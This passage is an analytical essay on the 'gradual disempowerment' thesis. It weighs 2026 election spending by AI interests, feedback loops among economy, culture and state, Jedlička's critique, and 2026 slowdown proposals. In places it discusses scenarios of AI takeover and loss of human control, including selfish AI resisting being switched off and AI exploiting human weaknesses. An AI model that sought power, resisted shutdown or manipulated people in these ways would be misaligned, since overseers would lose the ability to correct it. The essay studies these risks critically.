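Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

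The main crypto network's victories in safe seats are weak evidence of influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes how cryptocurrency companies give modest sums to candidates who are bound to win, which rewards loyalty and improves the donors' record. The network backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Such donations may still give donors access to the people who will write the laws.

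In New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI safety, in a Democratic primary. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's network may have gained nothing from the result.

Public opinion is one explanation for the poor results. Before the elections, Public First's founder, Brad Carson, told the news site NOTUS that he would rather have $50 million and 85 per cent of the public than $100 million and 15 per cent. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win.

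A national swing against the Republicans explains at least as much. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing. Public First's record supports this, since the network promoted the same cause in both parties but won with Democrats and mostly lost with Republicans. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But he expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less and to pass stronger laws on advanced AI, which would still need the president's signature. He also reports a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans on data centres could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American capacity.

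In the terms of the calculation above, the share of influence passing from the AI economy to the state through elections was close to zero in 2026, and voters pushed back through the state and the economy. This is evidence against strong mutual reinforcement in the present, but much weaker evidence about the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because nearly all of these voters still had work and human officials counted their ballots.

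One election is also a small sample. White recalls that the crypto industry took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. It spent $64 million to keep him from returning in 2026, but he won. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is committed to several election cycles. Companies can also lobby over the wording of a bill after an election, and Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the industry's groups were already changing tactics in response to the backlash.

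Another reason for caution is that people who wanted stricter rules for AI companies relied partly on an AI company to pay for their campaign. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network. The company may well share the campaigners' interests on safety rules, but not necessarily on how much work machines should take over. If that funding stopped or changed sides, public opinion would have much less money behind it.

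### Turning the loops into a chain

Later writers have taken up the idea of mutual reinforcement in different ways. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loop starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. In its account, misaligned culture produces misaligned politics, which produces misaligned economic regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and distorts culture further. Kulveit and colleagues do not give any of the three systems priority.

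*Memetic Capture* treats the first step as already proven because recommendation algorithms have, it argues, radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the evidence is mixed. Around the 2020 American election, researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months and found no measurable effect on political polarisation. Three months may be too short to undo years of influence, but if the first step is weak, a loop that has to begin with culture is less likely to start.

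*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a "cascade" across three connected systems. In its scenario, money flows to industries that serve machines, while those that serve people slowly run short of capital. Governments notice only when an industry visibly collapses, and they focus on emergency relief. Elections continue, but representatives approve recommendations that they can't evaluate. This adds a plausible reason the state might fail to correct the other systems, which is that officials are too busy with the latest crisis to deal with its cause. The passage is no clearer than the 2025 paper about how strong the links are.

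*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) leaves out almost all of the feedback loops. Chin describes six catastrophic risks by seven characteristics, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and draws a flowchart for each from its source to the damage. He classes "gradual loss of control" as a non-linear risk involving many agents, and explains that non-linear risks tend to arise in systems with feedback loops and cascading effects. But his flowchart for it, based on the economic part of the 2025 gradual disempowerment paper, runs in one direction. Capable AI comes into widespread use, which displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive.

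That sequence leaves out culture and the state, and no later step in it affects an earlier one. In the calculation above, this amounts to setting *k* at zero and counting a loss of 5 where strong reinforcement would produce 25. Chin assigns each risk a hazard, an event and a consequence, as safety engineers do. This method encourages the omission because a linear sequence has no obvious place for a consequence that strengthens its own cause. Chin acknowledges that each flowchart covers only one scenario and that others are plausible.

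The simplification affects which remedy looks sufficient. Chin thinks it would be hard to intervene at the start of the chain because people want capable AI, so he recommends managing how society adopts it and ensuring that people's social and economic needs are met. In a one-way chain, a government payment to everyone who loses their work would break the last link and prevent the disaster. Under Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the same payment would keep people fed and housed but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

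## Does the argument need AI systems with bad goals, and who ends up in charge?

The feedback loops between the economy, culture and the state could operate even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. The best-known argument for AI catastrophe depends on much stronger assumptions. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets them out, aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Defenders usually add that power helps with almost any goal, so systems built for different purposes would all have a reason to seek it.

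The same paper points out a gap in this reasoning. A person could do a lot with a bank's money, but it doesn't follow that she would rob one tomorrow if she could get away with it. Defenders of the reasoning also have to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would disempower humanity to gain power. Kulveit and colleagues don't have to show this, because in their argument people can lose power without any AI system seeking it.

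### Selfish AI in 2023, obedient AI in 2025

In the 2023 overview, natural selection favours selfish AI systems, which eventually pursue their own goals against people. Critch and Russell's automated companies have no plan to harm anyone, but people run short of air and water because the companies have no reason to protect either. In a 2024 forum post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave an additional 50 per cent chance to this kind of ending, in which humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to advanced AI after its development, in a way that leads to extinction. Critch placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the 2040s.

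| Account | What the AI systems pursue | Who is in charge at the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023** | Their own spread and survival | AI systems that act against people |
| **Critch and Russell, 2023** | A vague mix of profit, size and status | Automated companies that nobody can stop |
| **Kasirzadeh, 2024** | Whatever their users want, including criminals and governments | Possibly nobody, after a collapse |
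| **Kulveit and colleagues, 2025** | Possibly just what each operator asked for | Institutions that no longer answer to people |
| **Drago and Laine, 2025** | What their owners want | The owners, at least for a while |

An invented town shows how obedient systems can produce a result that nobody ordered. Ten firms each employ 100 people at 50,000 a year, a wage bill of 5 million, and the staff spend four-fifths of their pay at the ten firms in equal parts. Software that could replace a firm's whole staff costs 1.5 million, and each firm asks its AI system whether to buy it. A firm that automates alone saves 5 million, pays 1.5 million and loses only 0.4 million in sales, because its former employees had spread their spending over all ten firms. It gains 3.1 million, so the honest answer is yes. When all ten firms follow the advice, each loses 4 million in sales and ends up 0.5 million worse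 off than before, and a thousand people are out of work. (This leaves out other costs, and anything the software's sellers might spend in the town.)

In his 80,000 Hours interview, David Duvenaud gave clickbait as a real example. Viewers often regret the time they spend on it, and its makers know what they are doing, but makers of longer educational videos get fewer views. Giving every video maker a perfectly obedient AI system would not change that.

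The 2025 conclusion that aligning individual systems is not enough depends on whom a system is aligned with. A system that served everyone in the town might refuse to recommend the software, or warn the town council. But a manager who wanted the 3.1 million could switch to a supplier whose system would recommend it. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, Duvenaud also discusses why AI alignment may become unpopular.

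The process that the 2025 paper describes could start without selfish AI systems, though they would speed it up. The paper doesn't assume that AI systems will behave well. It mentions that some might effectively own themselves, and that some might exploit human weaknesses for their own purposes.

### Advisers who warn their users

An AI system that served its user well would surely explain the trap the ten firms were walking into. It could also tell citizens which laws would protect them and help them organise. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, and says everyone who worries about gradual disempowerment expects any good outcome to depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with machine decisions.

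The town's managers would need an agreement they could enforce, because good advice would not be enough. An honest adviser would have to tell each manager that a firm that kept its staff while the other nine automated would lose 3.6 million in sales, against a loss of 0.5 million if it automated too. Every manager could understand the trap and still buy the software. Duvenaud compares this to the approach of a world war, which everyone may see coming while their efforts to prevent it add to the danger.

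AI might also help with enforcement. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, suggested that rival countries could build a system that they could all inspect and that would hold them to a treaty. Duvenaud agrees that the ability to coordinate will probably grow, but expects human influence to shrink meanwhile. If people lose their influence first, AI systems may do the coordinating instead.

The other difficulty is that the people who most need frank advice may not get it. Hardly anyone wants AI to help terrorists build bombs, but a government might also object to AI that could organise an effective protest against it. Duvenaud expects that governments could keep fully obedient systems for themselves and leave everyone else with "hobbled civilian versions". One sign of this already is that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests, according to reports and tests that Petr Jedlička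 of the Czech Academy of Sciences cites in *Why do we need social singularity?* These refusals are consistent with the country's content rules.

Jan Kulveit takes the point further in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a February 2025 post about conversations with critics. Alignment researchers often told him that future aligned AI would solve the problem, and that if it couldn't, everyone was doomed anyway. Kulveit accepts that better thinking might solve it. But he asks how anyone would get a superhuman system aligned with them personally. A company or a government would probably have built it, and by then weaker AI would already have changed that institution's incentives. Giving each person a faithful representative would first require a radical restructuring of society.

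The dispute continued in the comments on Mowshowitz's post about the 2025 paper. One commenter wrote that current technical plans were necessary but not sufficient, because nobody knew what to do even if the plans succeeded. Another disagreed and pointed to corrigibility, the property that lets people correct an AI system. Corrigibility would help a government that wanted to undo a bad decision, but it would help the ten managers less because they can already correct their systems.

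Duvenaud concedes that the outcome would probably be very good if everybody received a much more capable system on the same day, asked it what to do for the good of humanity and then did it. But he expects that better systems will reach people gradually, roughly in order of how much power those people already have, and that people will keep using them mostly for themselves.

### Whether the owners end up in charge

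If AI systems obey the people who own the companies running them and the people who hold public office, those people would seem to end up in charge. That would be terrible for everyone else but would not disempower humanity as a whole. A reader raised this objection in the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. The reader argued that if developers can make each AI system faithful to one person, most versions of the scenario don't end in an existential catastrophe, because a few greatly enhanced humans would still decide much of the future.

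Another commenter answered that having that much power would distort what those few people wanted, and trusted "exactly no one" to use it even for their own original purposes. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly argues that because a fully aligned system pursues human goals, one powerful enough to dominate humanity would give whoever controlled it an unparalleled concentration of power, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with that. These are strong reasons to fear the outcome, but somebody is still in control, which was the objector's main point.

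Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why owners would lose control too. One possible reason is that AI systems might work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. In the interview, Duvenaud compares the owners to a king who starts with absolute power and ends up as a figurehead, and calls it "very scary" to be the useless head of state of a machine economy one doesn't understand.

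Competition among owners gives another reason. Suppose two people each own AI companies worth 100, which grow by 20 per cent a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a quarter of the gains on things she wants, so her companies grow by 15 per cent a year. After 30 years her companies are worth about 6,600 and his about 23,700, so her share of the total has fallen from half to 22 per cent. She is far richer than before, but most of the wealth belongs to the owner who only reinvests. He could still decide to spend it, so people would lose power in this example only if he could no longer redirect his companies.

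Owners might also voluntarily give AI systems some of their wealth. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through human-owned companies called A-corps. It notes that the owner of a successful A-corp might rationally pay the AI a "salary" by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. It responds to fears of disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Duvenaud doubts that the most productive beings in an economy could remain without legal standing forever. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" in which humans fail to keep even a small income from the machines, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument.

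On Kulveit and colleagues' argument, disempowerment would remain a problem even if everyone on Earth held an equal share in every AI company. Equal ownership would be enough if concentrated power were the whole problem. But companies that paid out their profits would still lose ground to companies that reinvested them, and eight billion small shareholders would find it even harder than one large one to direct a business they didn't understand. This matters for policy because spreading ownership is much simpler than changing how companies compete.

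Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, thinks the most likely outcome combines gradual disempowerment with a coup. People slowly lose their connection to the state as it automates much of its military, and then somebody seizes power quickly. If a general announces on the radio today that he is president, people can call soldiers they know and ask whether it's true. If a few administrators controlled an army of robots, outsiders could not easily find out who was giving the orders. Kulveit agrees that the gradual process makes coups more likely. On Duvenaud's forecast, then, somebody probably would be in charge. The paper makes only the weaker claim that people could lose control even without a coup.

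### What Jedlička finds missing

In a paper published in August 2026, Jedlička objects that people would not accept these changes passively. He examines Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" together with the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, and credits both with looking beyond technology to economics, politics and culture. But he thinks both draw only superficially on history and social science, and so remain essentially technologically deterministic, by which he means that technology drives events and society mostly receives the effects.

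Jedlička's main objection is that both scenarios contain only positive feedback, so every reaction makes things worse. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a rumour about a bank makes customers withdraw their money and so weakens the bank, while negative feedback dampens it, as a thermostat does. He describes four kinds of mechanism that could slow, divert or reverse the process.

People respond to what they believe is happening, and their beliefs can change the outcome. If the public blames AI for layoffs that had another cause, that blame can still lead to a law. Jedlička thinks that societies that actively reflected on their condition could radically change their attitudes.

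English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and film and television writers struck over AI in 2023. Jedlička expects conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than workers hurt by earlier automation.

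Early institutional decisions can fix a technology's path for a long time, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did for the width of its railway tracks. Europe, China and the United States already regulate AI quite differently, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would happen the same way everywhere.

In one study, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People with such attachments may defend AI. Others may rebel, since psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try hard to restore it.

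Jedlička uses these mechanisms to develop the idea of a social singularity. Writers on AI usually use "singularity" to mean a technical threshold after which machines improve themselves and society changes beyond recognition. A social singularity happens when the expectation of that threshold becomes powerful enough to redirect the development of AI. It could come before the technical threshold and might even prevent it, which would make the prediction of that threshold self-defeating.

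Jedlička overstates the case against the 2025 paper when he says that its feedback is exclusively positive. Kulveit and colleagues discuss how the economy, culture and the state might restrain one another, and they propose taxes, regulation and new cultural norms as further restraints, but they argue that these would be weak. Another work he criticises, Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model of self-improving AI, explicitly assumes uninterrupted technical progress, and he says the rest imply the same assumption.

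He is right about conflict, though. The 2025 paper has only a few sentences on revolt, about how AI surveillance and autonomous forces could make protest much harder. It doesn't cover what people might do in the years before a government has such forces, when strikes and riots would still be effective.

His historical examples are less encouraging than his conclusion. He notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them. He also concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these paths is, so his paper gives good reason to expect a bumpier future but doesn't show that it would be safer.

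Jedlička doesn't discuss the 2023 accounts, but his criticism fits the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues better than it fits the 2025 paper. In their story of the autonomous economy, nobody strikes, riots or votes against automation, and the only campaigners are people who want rights for AI, who would count among Jedlička's loyalists. The criticism applies less to Critch and Russell, who describe courts trying to ban a harmful algorithm, regulators trying to understand the companies and, in the worst ending, people fighting. The resistance comes too late because people could not agree on when to slow down.

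### Noticing and stopping in 2026

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, because AI profits could pay for lobbying and advertising. By late 2026 many people had noticed at least some of what was happening. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC reported that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and that only 8 per cent thought development was too slow. Eleven days later CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) introduced gradual disempowerment itself to a mass audience.

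Earlier, in July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law for the leading companies that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

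This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a passive society, yet no binding international agreement followed. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general was still asking governments to develop a global framework within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). The European Union has binding rules, but they apply only within its market.

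The companies are in a similar position to the ten managers, because their leaders say they would prefer a slower pace but want a rule that also binds their rivals. Even discussing such a rule carries risks. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued four of the companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

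Five months is too short to call the effort a failure. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. That was unusually fast, partly because a small number of companies made the chemicals and could develop substitutes. Few companies build the most advanced AI, which should make an agreement easier, but almost every employer and ministry in the world might want to use it.

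The risks people noticed are a bigger problem for the objection. The letter concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and nearly everything in Amodei's proposal concerns dangerous models. A safe, well-tested model released after a 90-day wait could still replace an insurer's claims department or draft a ministry's regulations. A slower pace would help a good deal by giving people longer to respond, but it would not by itself keep them useful. A public that feared extinction might also relax once the models seemed safe. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise that no AI will ever take their voters' jobs and then to find that they have no workable way to slow automation.

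### What would make the loss permanent

People have recovered lost influence many times, so a gradual loss is a catastrophe only if something prevents recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not prove that disempowerment will be permanent, and that anyone who predicts this must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

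*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that outrage over whatever is in the news makes public deliberation look inefficient, so officials delegate more decisions to AI. People who no longer make these decisions then lose the ability to make them, and so can't contest what the AI decides. The early steps are plausible, but the paper doesn't show that contesting those decisions would become impossible rather than just harder. Officials who had forgotten how to write regulations could relearn by writing them, even if the results were bad for ten years.

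Kulveit and colleagues add pressure from other countries. A country that gave up the economic benefits of AI to keep its people influential might find that the most powerful economies were the ones where people had the least say. That makes recovering human influence expensive, though a country can choose to be poorer than its neighbours if they leave it alone.

Earlier accounts had simpler explanations for why people couldn't take back control. Selfish AI would resist being switched off, and a production web could use up the oxygen. The 2025 argument doesn't assume selfish AI, which is the premise critics doubt most, but without it the most obvious reason is gone. Automated police and soldiers could be another reason, but somebody or something would be giving them orders, and the outcome would then look much more like concentrated power or an ordinary AI takeover.

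Cultural change could make the loss of human influence permanent without any force, because people might stop wanting it back. Duvenaud expects machines to make most decisions even in a good future. He would judge the outcome by whether people would approve of how things had gone if the machines asked them. But their approval would mean little if the machines had also shaped their views.
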